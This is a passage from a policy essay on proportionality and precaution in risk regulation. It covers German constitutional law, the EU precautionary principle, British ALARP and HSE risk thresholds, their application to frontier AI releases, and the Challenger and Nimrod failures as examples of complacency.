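But once a danger passes, the court doesn't ask for much. In its 2021 ruling on Germany's climate law, the Federal Constitutional Court said it would find a breach of the duty to protect if the state had:

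- taken no precautions at all,
- adopted measures that were manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or
- fallen significantly short of the goal of protection.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court explained that a strategy that cut emissions without aiming for climate neutrality would have been manifestly unsuitable. The German law did aim for neutrality, and the court found no breach.

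Restrictions have to pass the stricter necessity step. The court doesn't apply the equivalent test to protection, which would make protection insufficient whenever another measure would protect people better without imposing a greater burden. A regulator who required only the cheapest of the cyber tests would probably satisfy the German standard, even if she ignored an equally cheap safeguard that worked better.

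The complainants who lived in Germany did win the climate case, but because of future restrictions on their freedom rather than the dangers of warming. The Federal Constitutional Court found that the emissions allowed before 2030 would push large reductions into later years, when the state would have to restrict people's freedom much more harshly. Complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could rely only on the duty to protect, because German restrictions would never apply to them, and their complaints failed.

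That argument could still help a technology regulator. If she lets a risky product spread now, she may have to restrict it more severely later, when many people depend on it. A company that objects to a modest rule today should have to count that later restriction as a disadvantage of permission.

### Precaution within limits

The precautionary principle deals with weak evidence more directly. It appeals partly because decision-makers have often ignored early warnings and allowed damage that timely action would have prevented, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The 1992 Rio Declaration has a mild version, limited to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. Applegate's *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle* describes a stronger core idea, in which the state restricts activities with uncertain but potentially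 serious consequences until it has largely resolved the uncertainty.

In its communication, the European Commission tried to keep the precautionary principle while preventing arbitrary bans and disguised protectionism. Environmental groups worried about the limits it might set on the principle. A week before the communication appeared, Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000) reported that the European Environmental Bureau, a network of such groups, had urged the Commission not to restrict the principle for financial reasons.

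Under the communication, officials identify the possible harm and have scientists evaluate it as completely as they can. If the evaluation leaves too much uncertainty, politicians decide whether the risk is acceptable. Any measure they take must be proportionate. It should treat comparable cases alike, resemble measures in similar fields, and take account of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. Officials must consider less restrictive alternatives that protect people equally well, and must not aim for zero risk. A total ban may be disproportionate in some cases but the only possible response in others.

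Alexy's formula gives a harm less weight when the evidence for it is weak, whereas the European Commission's communication asks for a measure in proportion to the *chosen level of protection*. Politicians choose how much protection people should get, and officials then look for the least restrictive measure that achieves it. An annex suggests that a cautious assessor with inadequate data could assume the worst case, though it admits that several worst-case assumptions together will exaggerate the risk. In the illustration, that assessor would leave the harm at 4 and refuse the release, even if she bore the burden of proof.

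The communication also gives public health more weight than economic considerations, which in Alexy's terms means that health has the higher abstract weight. If the benefit in the illustration is purely commercial, and health has an abstract weight of 2 against 1 for commerce, the weight of the weakly evidenced harm rises from 1 to 2 and equals that of the benefit. Since a measure survives a tie, the regulator's refusal would stand.

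European courts had already allowed restrictions based on this kind of evidence. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld a ban on exporting British beef, which the Commission had imposed to limit the spread of mad cow disease. The judges held that institutions need not wait "until the reality and seriousness of those risks become fully apparent".

The scheme's weakness is that everything depends on the chosen level of protection. The Commission calls this choice "eminently political" and accepts that doing nothing may be a legitimate response. A government that wants to please an industry could choose a low level and then follow the rest of the procedure faithfully. The consistency requirement limits this a little, because the government would have to explain why it protects people less from this industry than from similar ones. But the industry would reply that no other industry is similar,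 which is hard to dismiss when the technology is new.

Under the communication, protective measures stay in place while the science is inconclusive and the risk remains too high, and officials must re-examine them as new findings arrive. The communication also lacks a matching rule for decisions *not* to act. It would be sensible to re-examine those decisions in the same way, because the evidence for them is just as incomplete. Without such a rule, officials can become complacent after they first permit a technology.

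### Does precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, sees a deeper problem with the strong form of the precautionary principle, which places the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. His objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) is that such a rule leads "in no direction at all", rather than that it is too strict. He argues that every available step, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the rule forbids them all. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, which presents the same argument, distinguishes the strong form from the weak one, which applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage and doesn't reverse the burden of proof.

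Boyer-Kassem (2016), reviewing a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel in *Le principe de précaution est-il bien raisonnable ?*, asks whether a government should withdraw a vaccine that people suspect of being dangerous. The question illustrates the objection. Suppose the government's rule is to avoid anything that might plausibly kill many people. The rule would require withdrawing the vaccine, which might kill many people, but it would also require keeping the vaccine on the market, because the disease might return and kill many people too.

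In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel grants that the principle is notoriously difficult to define, and defends it as a family of rules. Each rule specifies how serious the harm must be, how much evidence must link it to the activity, and what precaution should follow. Steel interprets proportionality as two conditions on the precaution.

The first is consistency, which means that a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Withdrawing the vaccine fails this test, because the rule about plausible deaths recommends against both using the vaccine and withdrawing it. Keeping it in use while doctors watch closely for side effects might pass, if they could detect a dangerous pattern before many people died.

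The other condition, efficiency, applies to the precautions that remain. If several are consistent with the rule, the government should prefer those that do less damage in other ways. Boyer-Kassem also asks whether governments should cut emissions from mobile phones to prevent cancer, though nobody has shown that these emissions cause it. Suppose lower emission limits and a ban on children's phones would protect children equally well, and both pass the consistency condition. Efficiency then favours the limits, because children can still call home.

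These conditions answer part of Sunstein's objection. Consistency rules out self-defeating precautions, and the principle can then recommend any that remain. In the AI case, it is plausible that an immediate public release might help criminals attack hospitals, and that an indefinite ban might also leave hospitals exposed if defenders needed the model to find flaws in their own systems. A staged release, in which software maintainers get the model some months before everyone else, may avoid both dangers. If three months would be enough for them, efficiency counts against making everyone else wait a year.

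The conditions also correct the unequal discount in the illustration. A regulator has to apply the same standard of evidence to the risks of the technology and the risks of restricting it. She can't dismiss a hacking risk as speculative and then accept an equally speculative claim that delay will cause deaths.

But when every option might plausibly lead to catastrophe, no precaution passes and the rule still recommends nothing, as Sunstein says. Steel's approach then allows the regulator to use another version of the principle, perhaps one that requires stronger evidence of harm. That is reasonable, but most of the guidance then comes from her choice of version, and two careful regulators could choose differently.

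One could also reply that the precautionary principle doesn't always have to select a policy. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) distinguishes its use as a decision rule, which selects a policy, from its use as a procedural requirement, which constrains how people select policies. Sunstein's objection is to the decision rule. A procedural requirement such as "don't treat uncertainty as a reason to do nothing" excludes only one kind of argument, so it can't forbid every policy, but it also gives the regulator much less help than a decision rule would.

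Steel's conditions can restrict too much or too little. A rule that concerns only catastrophes will not reject a precaution for costing billions unless that cost is catastrophic, and the efficiency condition helps only if a cheaper precaution is available, so the rule may restrict too much. A company can also exploit a low standard of evidence by claiming that delay would itself be catastrophic, perhaps because its model might stop the next pandemic. If "might plausibly" is enough, the claim blocks the restriction. The regulator can exclude this claim by raising the standard for everyone, but that may also exclude the warnings about the model. The release would then go ahead if the law lets companies release whatever nobody has shown to be dangerous.

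## How do safety regulators turn "proportionate" into a duty?

British safety law requires an employer who creates a risk to reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable" and to justify leaving out any precaution. Engineers and inspectors call this standard ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

### From a mine road to a general duty

The test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, which the Board lost in the Court of Appeal in 1949. Part of a road in a mine had collapsed and killed a miner. According to *Case Law* (2011), a revision blog for safety students, timber supported other sections of the road but not this one, and the Board argued that supporting every road would cost too much for the risk involved. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and escapes liability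 only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

Parliament later made "reasonably practicable" the general standard in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and an employer who falls short of it commits a crime. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, tells its new staff to presume that the employer will adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

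Inspectors rarely have to judge from scratch what is proportionate. They compare what a company does with "good practice", the standards HSE has already accepted as satisfying the law. A company that wants to do something else must show that it works at least as well. HSE also warns its staff that a practice may be universal in an industry and still not be good enough, so companies can't lower the standard by all doing the same thing.

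HSE also ignores a company's size and finances when it judges whether a precaution is reasonably practicable, whereas Mougan and colleagues would let a small AI firm cite its size. A precaution that costs too much across a whole system may still be required where the risk is highest. The Coal Board could not excuse one dangerous stretch of road by citing the cost of supporting all its roads. Similarly, an AI company might show that checking every user's identity is disproportionate and still have to check the users who want help finding software flaws.

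ALARP differs most from the courts' proportionality test when several measures would be effective. The courts' necessity step favours the least burdensome one. Under ALARP, a company must choose the option that leaves the least risk, provided the cost isn't grossly disproportionate, even if another option is much cheaper and nearly as safe. This protects the public from needless risks in a way the courts' test does not.

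### Three regions of risk

A company could take every reasonable precaution and still run a plant that is far too dangerous. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) deals with this by dividing risks into three regions. HSE rules out risks in the unacceptable region whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Risks in the tolerable region may continue because people want the benefits, but the risks must be properly assessed, kept ALARP and reviewed periodically. Broadly acceptable risks are about as small as those that people ignore in daily life.

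HSE suggests these boundaries for one person's annual risk of death:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The upper limit is stricter for the public because other people impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE separately treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

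These figures come from political judgments as well as calculations. The limit for large accidents is based on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames, where ministers decided the risk was just tolerable after some improvements. The wider framework began with the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, asked HSE to publish guidelines on tolerable risk and wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

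HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming and forestry died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. These are averages, so some workers faced more danger, but a construction firm that only just met the limit of 1 in 1,000 would have had about twenty times the average death rate for its industry. Most of the pressure to improve therefore has to come from the duty to reduce risks further.

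That duty applies in all three regions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025) that a risk can be unacceptable even if the company has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. ONR then expects the company to stop operating unless there is no safer alternative. A risk can also be broadly acceptable even if the company has ignored a cheap safeguard. The company is still breaking the law, but ONR will not usually spend much time on it. These two cases are close to McMahan's distinction between disproportionate harm and unnecessary harm, and British regulators check for both.

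Average risk doesn't always determine how much attention a hazard gets. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the British public each year, which is below the broadly acceptable line. But some victims were tenants whose landlords had skipped simple safety checks to save money, and HSE still prosecuted such landlords and ran publicity campaigns.

### How gross is gross?

Suppose a chemical company could install a safety system for £3 million. Engineers expect it to prevent 0.5 deaths over its lifetime, and the regulator values each prevented death at £2 million, so the expected benefit is £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the system because it costs three times its expected benefit. (These figures are invented. HSE used about £1 million per prevented death in 2001, a figure borrowed from the appraisal of road schemes, and stresses that this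 isn't the value of any actual person's life.)

ALARP adds a disproportion factor, F. If C is the cost and B the benefit, the company may refuse the measure only if

C ÷ B > F

Here C ÷ B is 3. If F is 2, the company may refuse the system. If F is 10, the company must install it, and would have to even if it cost £10 million.

The result depends heavily on F, and there is no formula for it. The courts have given no authoritative guidance, so regulators still start from figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry. He proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is high. HSE treats these as rules of thumb, and its staff may also look at the factor that others have used for similar hazards. In the example, the company could refuse to install the system if it protected neighbours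 at low risk, but would have to pay for it if they were at high risk. If the system protected workers, the cost would be right at the limit, and the company and the inspector would probably disagree about whether the company had to pay.

High risk counts twice in this scheme, since it increases the expected benefit of a precaution and also raises the factor. HSE does this deliberately, citing Lord Justice Tucker, another judge in Edwards, who thought cost should matter less as risk increases. HSE adds that mistakes in the estimates kill more people when the risk is high.

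The second reason is sensible but doesn't fit the factors perfectly. HSE notes that estimates are usually least certain for unlikely accidents with very serious consequences. Each neighbour's risk from such an accident may be low, which suggests a factor near 2, even though an error here could do the most harm. HSE corrects for this partly by giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

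Uncertainty about the benefit can also matter more than the choice of factor. If the safety system might prevent anything from 0.1 deaths to one death, its benefit is between £200,000 and £2 million, and its cost is between 15 and 1.5 times the benefit. With the low estimate, the company could refuse to install the system even if the factor were 10, but with the high estimate it would have to install it even if the factor were 2. HSE therefore wants companies to show how their results change under different assumptions, especially when they use the analysis to reject a precaution. It doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis on its own.

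Regulators also limit what a company may count as a cost. It can include profit lost during a shutdown, but if the plant was due to shut for maintenance anyway, only the extra days count. The company must also subtract any savings. If the £3 million system would save £1.5 million in repairs, the net cost is £1.5 million, or 1.5 times the benefit, and the company has to install it under any of Locke's factors.

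Britain may soon weaken the test. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which was reviewing nuclear regulation for the government, recommended replacing "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate", a change that would affect safety law well beyond nuclear power. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, welcomed the recommendation, and his law firm had proposed almost the same wording to the taskforce. He cites a 2011 case in the UK's highest court, where a judge called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* adds that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and came 25 years before the Act that HSE now uses it to interpret.

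So the legal basis for gross disproportion is less secure than HSE's guidance suggests, but that doesn't show the new test would be better. If "proportionate" means that a precaution must be worth at least what it costs, the factor falls to 1, and the chemical company may refuse the £3 million system whoever is at risk. Under the taskforce's proposal, regulators would still consider the level of risk and could ask for more protection when it is high. But they would have to argue case by case for the extra protection that the presumption in favour of safety now provides.

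The campaign groups in the ONR-NGO Forum (2025) complained that the taskforce's interim report offered assertions without evidence. The government nevertheless accepted all the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, and HM Treasury's *Implementing the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce Review* (2026) commits the government to carrying out the resulting measures by December 2027. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the taskforce also wants the government, rather than individual regulators, to define tolerable risk. Ministers can claim more democratic authority than inspectors, but they also have an interest in the result because they are trying to get nuclear power stations built quickly.

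### Does "reasonably practicable" let employers escape?

In 2005 the European Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice over the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and it contains no exception for precautions that cost too much. *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) records the Commission's argument that British law allowed an employer to "escape his responsibility" by proving that protection would have been grossly disproportionate. The Commission also objected to weighing costs at all, because the directive's preamble says safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations.

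Britain replied that its test was objective and took no account of what an employer could afford. It also argued that criminal penalties deter employers better than damages do, because employers can insure against damages.

The Commission lost mainly because it combined the question of whether employers are liable for every accident with the question of how much they must do to prevent accidents. On the first, the court found that the directive doesn't require no-fault liability, under which employers must answer even for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented. On the second, the Commission conceded that the directive doesn't demand zero risk, and that an employer may decide that some risks are too small to need any precautions. It insisted only that the employer should remain responsible if an accident followed, which was the liability argument the court had rejected. Since the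 Commission had to prove its case and had not explained what else the duty required, the court dismissed the action.

The same day, HSE announced in *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) that the court had upheld a key element of British law. This overstates the result, because the court found that the Commission had not proved a breach, but it did not endorse gross disproportion as a good standard. HSE also reported that 1.1 in every 100,000 British workers died in workplace accidents in 2003, against an EU average of 2.5. HSE acknowledged that such comparisons need care. Countries differ in how many people do dangerous jobs, and the figures can't separate the effect of this phrase from that of inspections. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that the phrase had made British employers generally careless.

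The Commission was right that ALARP is incomplete. HSE accepts that people will sometimes be hurt even when a company has reduced a risk as far as the law requires, but ALARP doesn't determine who should pay for that harm. In Britain, injured workers rely on social security and on civil claims against negligent employers. Legislators could add no-fault compensation to ALARP. A company could then lawfully refuse the £3 million system but would have to pay if someone died, so it would have reason to estimate the risk honestly.

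### What carries over to frontier AI?

Safety regulators' numerical limits are hard to apply to frontier AI. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a discussion of thresholds at the AI Action Summit between AI developers, officials, and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. American aviation regulators allow a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Some participants doubted that anyone could set such a figure for frontier AI, because the systems are new and keep changing, there is little data on past incidents, and a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways. Others answered that the nuclear industry was also new when it began to discuss thresholds.

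That is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for complete data. But nuclear engineers could measure how often pumps and valves failed and combine the results into an estimate for the whole reactor. Nobody has similar figures for how often criminals will misuse an AI model, and criminals change their methods when defences improve.

HSE's limits for individuals work reasonably well for a factory because a limited number of people live near it. If an AI system exposed all eight billion people to a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, each person's risk would be at the edge of broadly acceptable, but about 8,000 people would die every year. A limit for AI would also have to cover total deaths. HSE's rule for large accidents is a better model because it combines a number of deaths with a frequency. Anthropic's draft bill also refers to 50 people, but it requires a "foreseeable" risk without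 specifying how likely the harm must be.

Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, suggest a way to use numbers without relying on them too much. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an activity must stop or be made safer. For example, a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, which is easier to test. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They also consider regulators the most legitimate judges of how much risk is too much.

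Suppose a regulator sets a risk threshold: no model may raise the annual chance of a £1 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Experts estimate that a model would exceed this threshold if it could solve 60% of the tasks in CyberGym, the broadest of the three hacking tests, so the company has to add safeguards once its model reaches 60%. (These numbers are invented too.) If criminals then build better tools around the model, it could exceed the risk threshold while scoring only 55%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most developers use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk and often neglect such outside changes. An explicit risk threshold doesn't prevent this error, but it gives the regulator a reason to lower the 60% figure when attackers improve.

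The duty behind ALARP is easier to apply to frontier AI than the numbers are. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to frontier AI, where the uncertainty is large and many harms are hard to value in money. But ALARP relies mainly on reasoned argument, and ONR reduces it to two questions: what more could the company do, and why shouldn't it? A regulator could ask an AI company why it had not given software maintainers access to a model that is good at hacking before releasing it more widely. The company would then have to show that the burden of delaying the wider release would be grossly disproportionate to the protection gained, and the regulator would not first have to prove how many attacks the delay would prevent.

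This would work less well than in a factory, because there is far less established good practice to compare the company with. For new technology, HSE applies whatever good practice exists, then presumes that the company will take any further precautions it can identify unless it shows that they would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Much would depend on the quality of the company's own argument, and such arguments can become empty paperwork, as happened with the RAF's Nimrod aircraft.

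ALARP also limits which benefits a company can cite. It weighs a safeguard's cost to the company against the harm the safeguard prevents, and excludes the technology's broader potential benefits. ONR doesn't consider "the need for decarbonisation" or "keeping the lights on" in its decisions, because it has no authority to judge them. Under the same rule, an AI company could not refuse a safeguard on the grounds that AI might one day cure cancer. This largely solves the problem of elastic aims, but it can leave out real losses. If a crude filter stopped doctors from getting useful answers, the company could count its lost sales but not the harm to patients.

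HSE's approach still leaves room for an elastic aim. HSE accepts that it can't reject a design if the "very essence or ethos of the business" would be impossible without it, and can then only ask the company to make that design safer. An AI company could claim that the essence of its business is to build the world's most capable model, which would prevent the regulator from asking for a weaker one. HSE expects such cases to be rare, since most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways. A regulator could also reply that the company's business is answering questions and writing code. But HSE has no rule for how broadly to describe a business. If the company's description prevails, only a limit on total risk could stop the model, and applying that limit would require a risk estimate that nobody can yet make reliably.

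## How have proportionate regimes become complacent?

ALARP relies on the company's own argument for accepting a risk, so somebody has to notice when that argument stops being true. Nobody with the power to act did so in time to prevent NASA's loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the Royal Air Force's loss of Nimrod XV230 in 2006, or the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Official inquiries into all three describe people who had accepted a risk for stated reasons. By contrast, officials began relaxing the American rules on genetic engineering in 1978, and no known disaster followed.

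### Seals that were never meant to burn

Two solid-fuel boosters, each built from steel segments, helped launch the space shuttle. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. On 28 January 1986 one of these joints leaked, and the shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the problem to the original design.

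A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, though designers had expected it to close. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, didn't think this mattered much. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, disagreed. One of them called leaving the design alone "unacceptable", but NASA kept the basic design.

NASA required vital systems to be fail-safe, so that one failure would not destroy the shuttle, and at first it counted the second ring as a backup for the first. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. The shuttle now needed a waiver of this rule to fly, and NASA approved one in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers told the Commission that they had kept relying on the second ring after the waiver because they believed it would work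 in all but the worst cases.

Meanwhile, hot gas was damaging the rings, which nobody had expected it to touch at all:

| Flight | What engineers found | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a ring by 0.053 inches | They didn't discuss it at the next flight's review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | They accepted up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
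| January 1985 | Gas had got past the first ring on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F | They called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A first ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the second ring was damaged too | They imposed a formal "launch constraint", then waived it for every flight |

By 1984, NASA's tolerance of O-ring erosion in the space shuttle's boosters looked a lot like calibrated risk acceptance. NASA had a reason for accepting the damage and a numerical limit on it, and engineers inspected the rings after each flight. The margin was only about 5%, although later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. Then the April 1985 flight produced almost twice the erosion that the analysis allowed for.

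Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, said the ring that failed had probably never worked and the leak check had missed it. Technicians pumped air into the joint before each flight to check for leaks, but at low pressure the putty that shielded the rings could hide a bad seal. He expected that raising the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch would expose such faults in future.

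The theory was reasonable, but the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%, and then to 88%. The April failure was in a nozzle joint, but engineers had used the same kind of analysis for the joints between segments, including the one whose leak destroyed Challenger. The astronaut Sally Ride, who sat on the Commission, thought that if the analysis was wrong about the nozzle joints, engineers should at least have suspected it was wrong about the joints between segments.

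Mulloy imposed the launch constraint himself and then waived it six times in a row. The officials above him who approved launches told the Rogers Commission that they didn't know about the constraint. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although nobody had fixed it. The engineer who wrote the request said he was responding to pressure from Marshall to clear old items from the list. Five days before the launch, somebody marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy called a clerical error.

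### The burden of proof moves overnight

The night before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures far below any the shuttle had flown in. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer. One NASA manager said the recommendation appalled him, and Mulloy objected to a new launch rule so late. Thiokol's managers conferred, overruled their engineers, and recommended going ahead.

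Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, first presented the case for delaying the launch, then changed his mind. He later explained that Thiokol was used to proving that its boosters were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which it couldn't do. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, had no data to quantify his fears. The people on the call started by assuming that the shuttle would fly, although nobody had changed NASA's rules about who had to justify what.

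NASA's own flight records would have helped Boisjoly. That night, managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, saw damage at both 53°F and 75°F, and concluded that temperature made no clear difference. After the accident, the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. Rings in the joints between segments had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

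NASA had raised the leak-check pressure on those joints before all four cold flights, so the pressure may explain some of the damage. Among the fifteen flights with the higher pressure, the rings were damaged on all four cold flights and on two of the eleven warmer ones. That is still a large difference, though it rests on very few flights. It doesn't prove that cold caused the damage, but it was a poor basis for launching with the joints at about 31°F.

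### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, also a member of the Commission, wrote his own appendix to its report. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* records that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that on the managers' figure NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

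The record of earlier flights supported the engineers' view. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had been unmanned. They said the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0", but Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

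Managers also had 24 flights without a disaster to point to. But that record could hardly distinguish the two estimates. If each flight has a probability p of disaster, and flights are independent, the chance of n safe flights in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of failure on each flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about 79% of the time. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, they would happen almost every time. So the record was only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' estimate as on the engineers', and someone undecided between the two beforehand should have remained nearly undecided.

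The damage to the rings was better evidence, because it showed that nobody fully understood the joint. Some officials found even this reassuring. Erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, so they spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge designed to carry its load without cracking. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the design has failed, and the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three.

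He then checked whether the booster seals were an exception by looking at the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and found a similar history. At first, NASA required two sample engines to run for twice as long as the period it wanted to certify. By the end, it certified some turbine blades for 1,375 seconds at full power, even though it had already found a crack at that running time. Aviation regulators count cracks as failures, but NASA stopped doing so and counted only broken blades, so by its definition no blade had ever failed. Feynman admitted that the new rule might be safe if cracks always grew slowly, but he doubted that NASA knew they did.

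### Gamblers or believers?

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time", and Feynman compared their reasoning to Russian roulette. Press coverage made it look as if the managers had broken rules to stay on schedule.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from a similar suspicion, but after years studying the records she concluded that the accident came from mistake rather than misconduct. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) made the term "the normalisation of deviance" famous. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines it as the process by which departures from an organisation's norms become an ingrained part of how it works. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan rejecting the comparison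 with Russian roulette. A gambler knows there is a bullet in the gun, but in her account both engineers and managers believed it was safe to fly, based on analysis and successful flights.

Boisjoly's testimony partly supports Vaughan. He told the Rogers Commission that test results had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions, so even an engineer who later opposed the launch had accepted some of the damage for a while. But by July 1985 he was warning his superiors in writing that the same failure in another joint could kill the crew. That autumn another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, wanted to stop shipping boosters, and later regretted that he hadn't told the right people. Vaughan's explanation fits the early years better than the final months, when some of the people who worked most closely on the rings no longer trusted them. The Commission also found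 that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, which sounds more like self-interest than shared belief.

The disagreement matters for designing safety regimes because punishing recklessness may deter people who gamble knowingly, but it does nothing about people who sincerely think they are being careful. Those people need an outsider who doesn't share their belief.

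NASA had very few such people. The Rogers Commission noticed after many hours of hearings that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. Nobody had invited them to the call on the night before the launch. Marshall's head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development. At headquarters, the chief engineer had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

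In 1983 NASA also stopped requiring project offices such as Marshall's to report most safety problems and trends to the shuttle programme's managers. The safety director who proposed the change later said he was trying to streamline the system because he considered the old requirements unproductive once the shuttle was in regular operation. The change applied proportionality to reporting, and it took effect just before O-ring damage became frequent.

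### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

Nimrod XV230 was an RAF surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why.

Unlike the shuttle, the Nimrod had a recent safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to use. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, *The Nimrod Review*, 2009). The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000.

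The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod missed the danger that destroyed aircraft XV230, which was that fuel could reach a very hot pipe. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that design flaws dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

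He attributed this to a widespread assumption among the people involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes him describing the result as a story of "incompetence, complacency and cynicism". The safety case was supposed to show whether the aircraft was safe, but the people who prepared it took the answer for granted. An engineer who is already sure that an aircraft is safe is likely to treat missing evidence as a paperwork problem, and has little reason to inspect the pipe.

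The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it sounds. More than ten of those years came before the last of the three design flaws was introduced, so little could be learned from them about the aircraft flying in 2006. And Risktec mentions several earlier incidents that should have served as a "wake up call".

In a later speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said that the outsourced safety case had produced a lot of paper declaring the aircraft safe when it clearly was not. He also said that budget cuts and a major reorganisation at the ministry in the preceding years had distracted people from safety. These failures could all happen without anyone misjudging how much precaution a known risk warranted. A rule about proportionate precautions cannot apply to a risk nobody has identified, however high it sets the factor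 for gross disproportion.

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. He particularly welcomed a new independent authority for military airworthiness and a new approach to safety cases. But QinetiQ had already been nominally independent, so what the new authority checks matters more than its place in the organisation.

### Rules scaled to the size of a bank

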